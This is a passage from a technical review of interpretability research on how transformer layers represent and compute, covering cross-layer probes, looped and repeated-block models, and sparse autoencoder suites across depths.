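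Preferences could be predicted from almost every layer. The correlation between predicted and actual preferences on new tasks was already about 0.6 at layer 2, and it peaked at about 0.83 around layers 29 to 32. But the probes from layers 2 to 17 were nearly perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59. Within the later group, any two probes had a cosine of at least 0.5, and adjacent ones at least 0.8. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional stream typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.01.

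Applying the probes at other layers supported the same conclusion. A probe trained at any layer from 26 onwards predicted preferences well at the others in that range, but probes transferred poorly between the early and late parts of the model. The stream seems to represent preferences in one format from about 40% of the model's depth almost to the end. Layer 17 is outside this range, so the format doesn't cover the whole middle of the model.

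This stability could simply result from carry-over from earlier layers. To see where the direction influences Gemma's choices, the researchers added each layer's probe direction to the residual stream at that layer while the model was reading the tasks. This had a large effect between layers 17 and 26 but little effect after layer 35, even though a probe could still read the information there.

Deleting the direction left the model's choice unchanged in 98–99% of cases at every layer tested. The researchers suggest that the choice also depends on many other directions. So the experiment is good evidence that one readable direction is stable across layers, but Gemma also represents its preferences elsewhere.

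### A probe for Greek word order

*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) found a middle range with different boundaries. In Modern Greek, the verb can come before or after its subject without changing the meaning, because word endings mark each word's role. The researchers made 128 sentences, half in each order, and trained probes to tell the two orders apart in a 32-layer Greek model based on Llama-3.1-8B.

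Probes trained at one layer worked at many others between roughly layers 5 and 19, counting from 0. The researchers also trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 together and applied it to the earlier layers, where its AUC fell below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. The researchers conclude that the late layers recode word order towards the standard form.

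In the early layers with the significant effect, the late probe labelled nearly every sentence as standard, including 99.3% of the unusual sentences and 98.0% of the standard ones, so it was right 49.3% of the time. A shift in the average between early and late layers would be enough to cause most of this. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, was also below chance, which suggests some reversal of the two classes in addition to the shift.

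The researchers point out that the probes' weights change sign around layer 22, which would explain such a reversal. But the late probe's training data came from both sides of that layer and included the final layers, where word order was hardly readable.

A more basic problem is that these probes don't measure directions in the stream. Zacharopoulos and colleagues reduced the activations for each sentence and layer to their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. Information can move from one coordinate to another without changing the overall distribution of the activations, so these four numbers could stay the same even if every feature changed direction. They could also change because the stream grows or a few activations become very large. The results held up with 1,024 sentences and in two related models, but these models share a Llama base. The study shows that the activations change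 in some way late in the model, but it is weak evidence about whether the middle layers share directions.

### Good probes can disagree

Training a probe at each layer and comparing the probes' directions is not enough to tell whether the layers share a format, because two different directions can work equally well if the features they read are correlated. Suppose all examples of one class are at (1, 1) and all examples of the other are at (−1, −1). A probe that reads only the first coordinate classifies every example correctly, and so does one that reads only the second, yet their directions are at right angles.

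Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a milder version of this in Qwen3-0.6B. At each layer, Nabi found two directions for separating 200 mathematical problems from 200 factual questions, one by subtracting the average vectors of the two groups and the other by training a classifier. Both separated the groups almost perfectly at every layer. The cosine between them was about 0.99 at layer 1 but only about 0.75 around layer 15, and it averaged 0.85. Since two directions from the same layer can differ this much, a cosine of 0.75 between probes from different layers wouldn't by itself show that the format had changed.

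Nabi also compared the model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The cosine between the two versions' directions averaged only 0.45, but each version's own direction separated the groups almost perfectly. The task was very easy, since a classifier that saw only which words appeared in the text was right 96% of the time. With so many clues in the wording, it isn't that surprising that many directions can separate the groups.

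Applying an old probe to new vectors is a better test of a shared format than comparing directions. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used both methods on probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones. Further training of four models rotated the direction between the two groups by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes, applied unchanged, did about as well as before, with changes in AUC between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test. Tsatsos compared versions of a model, not layers, but the geometry is the same, and a moderate rotation can leave a direction usable for detecting a feature.

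Unlike a probe, a dictionary must reconstruct the vector. If a feature has length 1 and its direction rotates by 35 degrees, the best reconstruction with the old direction leaves an error of length 0.57, so it misses about a third of the feature's squared length. Layers can therefore have formats similar enough for a probe to work across them but too different for a shared dictionary to be accurate.

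### What changes in the middle

Layers can share a format and still differ in how much information they contain and how they arrange it. Lad and colleagues tested where word meanings are easiest to read. They trained probes to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell.

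In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a much wider range of tasks. They used the vectors from each layer as summaries of texts and scored them on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

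This makes sense if the last layers discard information that the next-token prediction doesn't need. It doesn't show that the middle layers share a format, since the researchers evaluated each layer separately.

Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the vectors at each layer spread out. They calculated the share of the total squared length that lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, then took the entropy of these shares. If two directions each have half the total, the exponential of the entropy is 2, so the data effectively fill two dimensions. If one has 99% and the other 1%, the exponential is 1.06. In models that predict the next token, the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, a pattern they call a "compression valley".

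The middle layers could show this drop without losing information, because the measure doesn't subtract the mean, so a large component shared by all tokens lowers the entropy. In the toy case where every vector is (10, ±1, 0), the shared component accounts for 99% of the squared length, but the sign of the second coordinate can still be read exactly. A first token with very large activations could have the same effect.

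Intrinsic dimension instead measures how many coordinates are needed to describe the data locally. A spiral on a sheet of paper extends in two dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number specifies a position along it. *The Geometry of Hidden Representations of Large Transformer Models* (Valeriani et al., 2023) studied models of proteins and images. It found that intrinsic dimension rises in the first layers and then falls considerably in the intermediate ones, and that meaningful categories are easiest to recover near the end of this first peak.

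*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng et al., 2024) found a comparable peak in five language models. The layers at this peak were the first whose vectors worked well for other language tasks.

A model can have both a peak in intrinsic dimension and a valley in entropy, though the two may seem contradictory. Estimates of intrinsic dimension usually rely on distances between neighbouring points, which don't change when a constant is added to every vector. The vectors could therefore have one very large component in common and still vary in many other directions. Neither measure changes when the vectors are rotated, so neither can show that layers share a format. But if intrinsic dimension rises and falls within the middle layers, these layers can't all have the same geometry, and dictionaries at different depths might need different numbers of latents.

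### Do the middle layers share a format across languages?

A format can also be shared across different inputs at the same layer. If a model's middle layers represent "dog" and its Greek translation with very similar directions, those layers might be language-neutral. In principle, this could be true at both layer 10 and layer 20, even if the direction for "dog" differed between the two layers.

Wendler and colleagues (2024) provided some of the best-known evidence for a shared format in the middle layers. They found, according to the summary in *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), that Llama-2's intermediate states first become more similar to English and then move towards the language of the input. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to other kinds of input, such as code and images. It proposes that models place inputs with similar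 meanings close together in the middle layers, whatever their form.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained 40 small models, each with 12 layers and 310 million parameters, some only on English and others on English plus one of eight other languages. To compare two models, they rotated one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then checked where 1,000 other concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as whether "wedding dress" was closer to "red" or "white".

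The bilingual and English-only models differed from each other more than English-only models trained from different random starting points did. On average, the difference was largest in the middle layers. It remained when the models had seen the same amount of English, and it still peaked in the middle layers when the researchers scaled all vectors to the same length.

The result partly depends on the measure. With the ordinary variation between training runs subtracted, the average disagreement about positions along the contrasts was 0.386 in the layers' outputs and 0.014 in the token embeddings. For disagreement about which concepts were each other's nearest neighbours, the corresponding figures were 0.015 and 0.029, so the layers' outputs differed less than the embeddings. The second language seems to move concepts along particular contrasts without changing their nearest neighbours much.

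This is evidence against middle layers being neutral in the strong sense of being unaffected by the training languages, but the languages could still share representations there. If English and Chinese use the same representations, learning Chinese should affect English concepts most in the layers where the two languages overlap, which could well be the middle ones. A more direct test would compare the same concept in both languages, layer by layer, within one bilingual model. The models are small, with only one training run for each bilingual condition, so larger multilingual models may behave differently.

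Separately trained models can have similar relations between their vectors without sharing a format. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a probe for one can run on the other without conversion. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes moved this way had an average AUC of 0.48 on trivia questions, about chance, compared with 0.97 within the same model. Describing each vector by its relation to 300 reference examples instead raised the average between models to 0.94. The two models evidently arrange the information in similar ways but use different directions. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a learned map to move probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. They worked reasonably well on most datasets,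 but not on those about programming code and the language of a text. Whether two models appear to have similar relations also depends on the measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can rank all distances in the same order, and therefore give every point the same nearest neighbours, but still fail a test based on CKA.

Layers of one model are more likely than separate models to share directions, as well as relations between representations, because they all read from and write to the same residual stream.

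### A "workspace" in the middle layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, proposes a more specific kind of shared format and identifies the depths at which it appears. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for deliberate reasoning and speech when it enters a workspace that many parts of the brain can access. The researchers looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5.

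Their method, the Jacobian lens, is a variant of the logit lens. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the stream affect the final vector at the same and later positions, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix Jₗ. The lens is then

JacobianLens(hₗ) = softmax(Norm(Jₗhₗ)·W_U)

This gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The researchers used CKA to compare these directions between layers and found three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle, and a few layers at the end. The middle block, which they call the workspace, runs from about layer 38 to about layer 92. They note that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that comparing only some of the layers made the blocks look sharper.

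Within this block, the lens tends to show concepts that the model is using but hasn't written, and these stay fairly constant from one position to the next. The lens's output is mostly noise before the block and mainly the next token after it.

The researchers acknowledge that the lens may simply work badly in the first third, so they also looked for a boundary without it. They filled the blank in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two country names' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the stream changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to its value for one country and then switched abruptly to its value for the other. This is decent evidence, independent of the lens, that something changes at that depth.

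The CKA and lens results are weaker evidence for a format with fixed directions. If all the token directions rotated together between layers 40 and 80, CKA would be just as high, and the lens would still work because it has a separate matrix for each layer. Later components reportedly read the token directions more broadly than other directions in the stream, which we would expect if many layers shared a format. Applying the layer 40 matrix at layer 80 would test more directly whether the directions stay fixed.

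The workspace is also a small part of the stream. At a typical position, about 25 token directions are active, and they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. Even if the workspace keeps the same directions throughout the block, a dictionary also has to represent the rest of the stream, and the workspace experiments don't establish how stable the rest is.

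## Do the middle layers perform the same computation?

Llama2-7B fails when copies of its centre layer replace the other middle layers, so those layers don't all compute the same function. They could still perform similar kinds of computation, with each layer improving a shared estimate, or they could perform different computations that depend on each other.

### Refinement or circuits?

On the *iterative refinement* account, the residual stream holds an estimate, such as a prediction of the next token, and each layer makes it a little better. In the simplest version, every layer applies the same operation. Suppose the right value is 8 and each layer moves the estimate x halfway towards it:

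x ← x + ½(8 − x)

Suppose each layer moves a number halfway to 8. Starting from 0, four layers produce 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 in turn. Removing any one layer changes the final result to 7, swapping two layers leaves it at 7.5, and adding a fifth changes it to 7.75.

On the *circuit* account, layers do different jobs in a required order. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated text. An attention head in one layer records at each position which token came before it. A head in a later layer needs these records to find a position where the preceding token matches the current one, and it copies the token at that position.

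The refinement account predicts that each extra pass helps less than the one before and that no single layer is essential. The circuit account predicts that certain pairs of layers depend heavily on each other, and perhaps that problems with more steps need more layers.

A model can tolerate missing layers even if its layers are specialised, so this tolerance is not good evidence of refinement. If a circuit matters for only 5% of tokens, destroying it hardly changes average performance. Layers that do different things can also be swapped with little harm, as in the earlier quotation example. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* reports that up to half the layers of some models can be removed with little loss of accuracy at answering questions, but this was after some fine-tuning.

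Conversely, a model can reuse the same weights throughout its depth and still be sensitive to the order of its layers. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares looped models, which run the same block of layers repeatedly, with models that grow during training by duplicating layers in the middle. The fully looped model was more sensitive to reordering. Giving it four separate layers at each end, with a four-layer block run four times between them, restored its tolerance to reordering. In these models, tolerance seems to depend more on having separate layers at the ends than on whether the middle layers share weights.

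The two accounts also overlap. Ten layers could all improve the same prediction by performing different operations on different evidence.

### How much do later layers depend on earlier ones?

A better test is to change one layer and see what happens to the others. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They used ten GSM8K problems because earlier studies had found mathematics especially sensitive to layer changes.

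They skipped one layer and compared each later layer's update, u, with its update after the skip, ū:

relative change = ‖u − ū‖ / ‖u‖

A value of 0 means the later layer wrote the same thing, and 1 means the change was as large as the original update. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so that a dependence would show up even if the model rarely used it.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the updates from later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet layers in both halves were about equally important for the predictions. Csordás and colleagues conclude that layers in the second half make mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

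They then skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had little effect, except for a few near the top. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the final prediction around the midpoint. So the second half seems to work mainly on the current prediction instead of computing results that later tokens can use.

Some of the contrast between the halves may reflect the size of the updates. Updates become much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, especially those from attention, and grow again only in the last few layers. Since every layer normalises its input, a small update changes the next layer's normalised input only slightly, whatever either layer computes. The effect on later positions should also decline with depth, because fewer attention layers remain to carry the information.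 But this decline would be gradual, and 40 layers still remain at the midpoint.

The same paper also contains evidence for circuits. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread any further. Most pairs of layers showed little dependence, but a few showed a lot, and some of these were far apart. We would expect this if a later layer uses what a particular earlier layer wrote. A model can therefore contain circuits even if much of its second half refines the prediction.

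The contrast between halves is less pronounced in the Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, is unusual in that its early layers seem to add information to the stream without building on what other layers computed at earlier positions. The model starts to combine this information across positions only around layer 40, with one layer doing much of the combining, and almost all the earlier layers matter at that point.

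To find out what a larger model does with its extra layers, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They take this to mean that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. That seems plausible, although they tested only one pair of models. But the result isn't evidence for refinement over circuits, because a fixed sequence of different jobs could also be spread over more layers.

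### Do harder problems use more depth?

If a model solves a problem by combining intermediate results, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance for later positions. For example, four layers with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a score of 2, and reversing the importances raises it to 3.

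They compared MATH problems of different difficulty levels and MQuAKE questions that require different numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. The depth score didn't increase with the difficulty of the problem or the number of facts. They also replaced individual tokens' vectors with an uninformative average at different depths. In an arithmetic example, the model needed every token until about the middle layers, and later steps of the calculation didn't use later layers.

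This is decent evidence that these models don't adjust their depth to the problem. It is weaker evidence against circuits, because a circuit could occupy the same layers every time. Csordás and colleagues describe the models as using a fixed circuit and a fixed amount of computation. A model can also take more steps on a harder problem by writing a longer solution, without using more layers per token. An average over all layers could also miss a small change in a few important ones.

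Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps in the examples that Csordás and colleagues inspected, so an ordinary transformer can learn to do this. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a transformer that reuses its layers. It was also stronger when models were trained only on the answers, perhaps because they no longer had to predict the questions, which are unpredictable. On longer multiplication and division problems, training only on the answers raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36% to 63% and a standard transformer's from 41% to 48%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had little effect on the depth it used, which suggests that the pattern is hard to change after pretraining.

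The extra layers may still be useful. Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 open models, deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks even after accounting for width. Many small adjustments to a prediction could still improve it.

### Training a model to repeat its middle

Training a model that has to reuse one operation is a more direct test of whether that operation could replace many layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model, Huginn-0125, with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two first layers (the prelude, P), a core of four layers that it runs repeatedly (R), and two last layers (the coda, C). They kept the first and last layers out of the repeated core partly because earlier studies had found that these layers differ from the middle ones in ordinary models.

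For a text x and r passes through the core, the model computes:

- e = P(x)
- s₀ = random numbers
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r
- next-token probabilities = C(s_r)

The core receives e on every pass. Geiping and colleagues explain this by analogy with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a guess to reduce an error and needs the data at every step. The halving rule above is a simple case. With a target of 8, starting at 0 gives 4, 6 and 7, and starting at 16 gives 12, 10 and 9. The rule approaches 8 from either start only because every step uses the target.

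During training, the number of passes varied randomly around an average of 32. With 32 passes, the eight layers give a depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Getting the model to use this depth was difficult. In one failed run, the model produced almost the same vector for every token. In another, it learned not to use the previous pass's result, so it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one.

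The successful model depends heavily on repetition. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version with the same layers but only one pass through the core. The scores below are percentages:

| Model | Training tokens | Passes | ARC-Easy | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with one pass | 180 billion | 1 | 46.4 | 73.2 | 2.2 |
| Huginn, early version | 180 billion | 32 | 53.6 | 80.6 | 10.2 |
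| Huginn, early version | 180 billion | 1 | 34.0 | 54.1 | 0.2 |
| Huginn, final version | 800 billion | 32 | 69.9 | 93.5 | 42.1 |
| Huginn, final version | 800 billion | 1 | 34.9 | 47.1 | 0.0 |

On SciQ, a set of science questions like ARC, Huginn barely improved between 180 and 800 billion training tokens when it ran its core once, but improved greatly when it ran the core 32 times. What it learned in that time must therefore depend on running the core repeatedly.

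The comparison with the one-pass model shows that repeating the computation helps, but not that it works as well as having distinct layers. The two models have the same number of parameters, but Huginn does far more computation. The final version of Huginn performed about as well as the first OLMo-7B on most standard benchmarks, although its training used about as much computation as a 32-billion-parameter model would need. Its training data and schedule were also untested, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating layers either.

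Huginn seems to use different amounts of depth for different inputs, unlike the models that Csordás and colleagues tested. Its accuracy on the harder ARC questions stopped improving after about 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained no worked examples, and after about 32 when it contained 25 to 50. But problems that people would call harder don't always need more passes. When Geiping and colleagues stopped the model once another pass barely changed its prediction, questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more passes on average than high-school mathematics.

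### Different layers inside a repeated block

Even in Huginn, the repeated unit is a block of four layers with different weights, not a single layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* examines what happens inside such blocks.

A toy block with two layers shows how a repeated computation can settle down while its layers keep doing different things. Layer A halves a number and adds 3, and layer B subtracts 1. Starting from 0, the successive values are:

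| Pass | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Eventually | 5 | 4 |

Each layer's output stops changing from one pass to the next, but the layers' outputs never become equal to each other. This pattern appeared in the looped models Huginn and Parcae, and in a Llama model retrained to repeat a block of layers. Each layer's attention was most similar to its own attention on other passes, not to its neighbours' attention. In the retrained Llama, the prelude and coda kept the roles of the original first and last layers, and the block cycled through the stages of the original middle layers. So even when a model is trained to repeat its middle layers, the layers inside the block seem to perform different computations.

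Ouro, which repeats its entire stack, didn't settle into a fixed cycle. It has no separate last layers to produce the next-token prediction, so each pass moves the residual stream towards that prediction. The early layers of the next pass then partly reverse this. A block can repeat usefully only if it can use its own output as input, and Ouro has to use some of its layers to make that possible.

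The researchers also tested stability by training small versions of Parcae that multiply the previous state by a number ρ before each pass adds to it. If each pass adds 3 and ρ is 0.25, the state settles at 4. If ρ is 1, it grows without limit. The models trained with at most 16 passes, but with ρ = 0.25 their predictions and the roles of their layers stayed stable for up to 128. With ρ = 1, predictions became worse beyond 16 passes and the layers' roles drifted. A repeated operation therefore keeps the same function only if its input stays within the range it had during training.

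Several other projects from 2026 add repetition to existing models. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) trains pretrained models further so that they can run a shared core 4, 8 or 32 times on average, with the number of passes chosen at run time. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) compares 1 to 4 passes in Ouro and 1 to 8 in retrained versions of Llama and OLMo on tasks that require several software tools. It presents changing only the number of passes as a way to isolate the effect of repetition. But a model trained to use several passes can do unusually badly with one. In the comparison above, Huginn with one pass did worse than the model that had always used one.

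Repeating a block saves parameters but not computation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra pass adds the block's full running time, and that a standard implementation also stores separate attention keys and values for each pass.

### Running a frozen block twice

Looped models learn to read their own output. It is more surprising when repetition helps a model that never trained for it. The best-documented case comes from a developer who writes as dnhkng and found that Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model, did better when it ran a block of seven middle layers twice. dnhkng (2026), in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, says that the change improved every benchmark on a public ranking of open models. The model card, *RYS XLarge*, lists these changes relative to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B:

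| Benchmark | What it tests | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | +17.72% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | +8.16% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | +2.58% |
| BBH | A mixture of difficult tasks | +2.51% |
| MMLU-PRO | Knowledge and reasoning | +0.31% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | −2.05% |
| Average | | +2.61% |

So one benchmark got worse. The figures are probably relative changes, not percentage points, because if they were points, the average score would have risen by the mean of the six changes, 4.87, instead of by 2.61. A large relative change can be small in absolute terms. For example, a rise from 10 to 11.8 points is an 18% increase.

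According to dnhkng, repeating a single layer did nothing, repeating too many made the model worse, and only blocks of about seven layers worked. dnhkng concludes that training creates circuits that function only as a whole. This fits the results better than pure refinement, under which repeating any layer should help at least a little. But it is hard to generalise from the best block found by searching one model. Overfitting is less of a concern because the search used difficult maths questions and a test of emotional intelligence instead of the ranking's own benchmarks, though the gain on MATH is still close to what the search selected for. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, dnhkng searches newer models to see whether the effect was peculiar to Qwen2-72B.

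The second run can work only if the block's first layer can use a stream that has already passed through all seven layers. This is evidence that the stream keeps a partly shared format across the block, but not that the seven layers do the same thing.

*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes a related approach, Looped-Qwen3, which also repeats frozen middle layers but shrinks each update. This should help keep the residual stream within the range that the layers can process. In models like Huginn, training does this instead.

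### Do updates reinforce what is already there?

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how well each layer's update aligned with the existing stream while models solved GSM8K problems. In Qwen3-8B, updates from the outer layers tended to reinforce the stream's existing directions, while updates from the middle layers were closer to perpendicular or opposed them. Refinement in the middle layers may therefore not mean that successive layers push the stream in similar directions.

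The alignment pattern varies between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, alignment is clearly negative in the middle and then becomes increasingly positive. In Qwen3-14B it only weakens for a stretch, and in Gemma 3 12B it rises and falls throughout. Csordás and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, where most layers in the later part of the first half partly opposed the stream and the sign changed sharply around the midpoint.

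Zhang and colleagues interpret the weak and negative alignment as a sign that middle layers transform representations instead of just preserving them. But repeating exactly the same operation can produce alignment of either sign. In the halving example that starts at 0, the first update writes a new value, 4, and the next two reinforce it. When the example starts at 16, every update towards 8 opposes the current value. A negative value could mean that a layer is correcting an estimate that was too large, removing something no longer needed, or doing both while writing something new.

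Their other experiments are better evidence that the middle layers do something distinctive. The researchers made sequences that follow the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a classifier to recognise the rule from a layer's update with one vocabulary and tested it with the other. The classifier worked best in the middle layers, where the latest word was harder to identify. The middle layers therefore write more information about the relations between words than the outer layers, which write more about the words themselves.

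Zhang and colleagues also classified attention heads by whether they seemed to combine information or preserve it. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the combining heads reduced GSM8K accuracy the most, removing random heads reduced it less, and removing the preserving heads reduced it the least. This suggests the classification captures something useful, although it is rather indirect because it uses only the lengths of the heads' outputs over time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of heads alternate between middle layers, so even nearby layers may have different roles.

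### A grammar with a known solution

It is hard to tell whether a language model's layers refine or build on each other without knowing what algorithm the model uses. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studies a task with a known best solution. The data come from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules. Each hidden symbol expands into two or three symbols at the level below, and the lowest level is the text. The model has to predict the last token from all the others.

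The best method has two passes. The inside pass starts from the tokens and computes which hidden symbols could have produced them. The outside pass, which needs those results, then works down from the most abstract symbols to the missing token.

The grammar is simple enough that Parley could calculate the loss a model should reach at each stage of learning. A model that uses only the previous two tokens can narrow the third to about two candidates, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If it can't distinguish whether the last rule produced two symbols or three, the loss is about 1.21. During training, the loss levelled off near the predicted values before falling further, and each drop coincided with another hidden symbol becoming readable from the model's activations.

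Parley trained GPT-2-style models with 6 and 12 layers. In both, a probe could read the most abstract of the tested hidden symbols from about the middle layer onwards, and the prediction gradually improved in the second half. Csordás and colleagues found a similar division, but Parley's task requires a sequence of different computations. The later layers may be working through different levels of the grammar, so gradual improvement in the prediction doesn't show that they repeat one operation.

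Extra layers also seem to spread out the computation in this task. Three layers weren't enough to reach the best possible loss, six trained better than four, and twelve did about as well as six. But when every rule produced exactly three symbols, three layers were enough, and each one completed another stage. So a model with few layers can complete a separate stage in each, while a model with many can spread the stages more gradually across its layers.

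This is only a model of language, with eight symbols at each level and a single token to predict. Parley also used probes instead of interventions, so the results show where information is readable but don't establish that the network follows the inside and outside passes exactly. Even so, knowing the algorithm makes it much easier to see why a smooth curve can hide distinct steps.

### Which kind of consistency survives?

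The middle layers don't all perform the same operation. Particular pairs of layers depend on each other, and even when the model repeats a block of layers, the layers within it keep different roles. Many layers in the second half do seem to serve the same purpose, improving the current prediction, but they can do this in different ways.

Many models still appear to tolerate small changes to their middle layers, with exceptions such as mathematics. The evidence also still supports a partly shared format across these layers, and repeated blocks provide some further support for it. A shared feature dictionary needs this kind of consistency, as in the Paris example.

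## How do learned features differ between early, middle and late layers?

Most researchers train a separate SAE for each layer, so they don't have to assume that layers share a format. With a set of these SAEs for one model, they can compare latents at different depths. But the SAEs can also differ for reasons that have little to do with the model, such as how strongly training penalised latent activity at each layer.

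### Twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small

Bloom (2024) published an early suite of this kind in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The twelve SAEs have 24,576 latents each and were trained with the same sparsity penalty. The table shows some of them, with layers counted from 0. Without an SAE, the model's loss is about 3.3.

| Layer | L0 | FVU | Latents that ever activate | Loss with the reconstruction |
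|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.009 | 80% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.030 | 86% | 3.48 |
| 5 | 44 | 0.051 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 7 | 57 | 0.069 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71 | 0.080 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 54 | 0.089 | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59 | 0.067 | 100% | 3.57 |

Bloom's written summary gives a starting L0 of 5 instead of 12. The 5 may come from the neighbouring column for total latent activity, which rises from 4.6 at layer 0 to 41 at layer 1. That increase suggests the first SAE reads the embeddings, before any layer has run.

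Much of the rise in L0 could come from the growing length of the residual stream. Suppose a feature has strength a, and one latent has exactly its direction. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is (a − f)² + αf, which is lowest at f = a − α/2. The latent therefore stays inactive unless a is greater than α/2. With α = 2, a feature of strength 0.8 is too weak to activate it. If everything in the stream is twice as long a few layers later, the same feature has strength 1.6 and the latent activates at 0.6, which raises L0 even though the stream contains no new features.

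Bloom acknowledges this problem, which made the fixed penalty effectively weaker in later layers. The same problem could explain why up to a fifth of the latents in the first few layers never activate.

Two of the trends are harder to explain by a weaker penalty. First, a weaker penalty should improve the reconstruction, but the FVU rises about tenfold between layers 0 and 10, so later activations do seem harder to reconstruct with a dictionary of this size. Second, L0 falls after layer 9, although total activity keeps rising. The SAE at layer 11 uses fewer latents than the one at layer 9 and still leaves less variance unexplained.

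The loss is only loosely related to the FVU. Between layers 5 and 9, the FVU rises by more than half while the loss stays at 3.45. The SAE at layer 11 has a lower FVU than the one at layer 10 but a higher loss, perhaps because it is applied to the residual stream just before the last layer, so only that layer can compensate for its error.

### Holding scale and sparsity fixed

Later suites rescale each layer's activations before training, which avoids the problem of growing length. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did this for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It also used TopK SAEs with K fixed at 50, so if some layers need more latents than others, the difference would have to appear in the reconstruction rather than in L0.

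They plot four SAEs at each of layers 7, 15 and 23, counting from 0. The SAEs explain a similar proportion of the activations at all three depths, roughly 64% to 76%. But the SAEs at layer 7 all increase the loss by about 0.2 or less, while those at layer 23 all increase it by about 0.3 or more. This fits the GPT-2 results, where errors near the end did more damage. The similar proportions also suggest that rescaling removes at least some of the apparent decline in reconstruction with depth, although the two suites use different models and different kinds of SAE.

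When He and colleagues measure reconstruction, they divide the squared error by the squared length of the activations without first subtracting the average activation, so their measure isn't the same as one minus the FVU. If the activations are (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), an SAE that always returns (10, 0, 0) explains 99% by this measure, but its FVU is 1. If later layers have a larger component that all tokens share, the measure will overstate how well SAEs reconstruct them.

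The loss increase also depends on the text and the version of the model. At layer 15, the wider SAE increased loss by 0.162 for the base model, but by only 0.090 for the instruction-tuned version on chat text. SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well on the tuned one at every layer except 31, the last. He and colleagues do not explain this exception. Fine-tuning may change the last layer's format more than those of other layers, because the last layer prepares the scores for the tokens the model writes.

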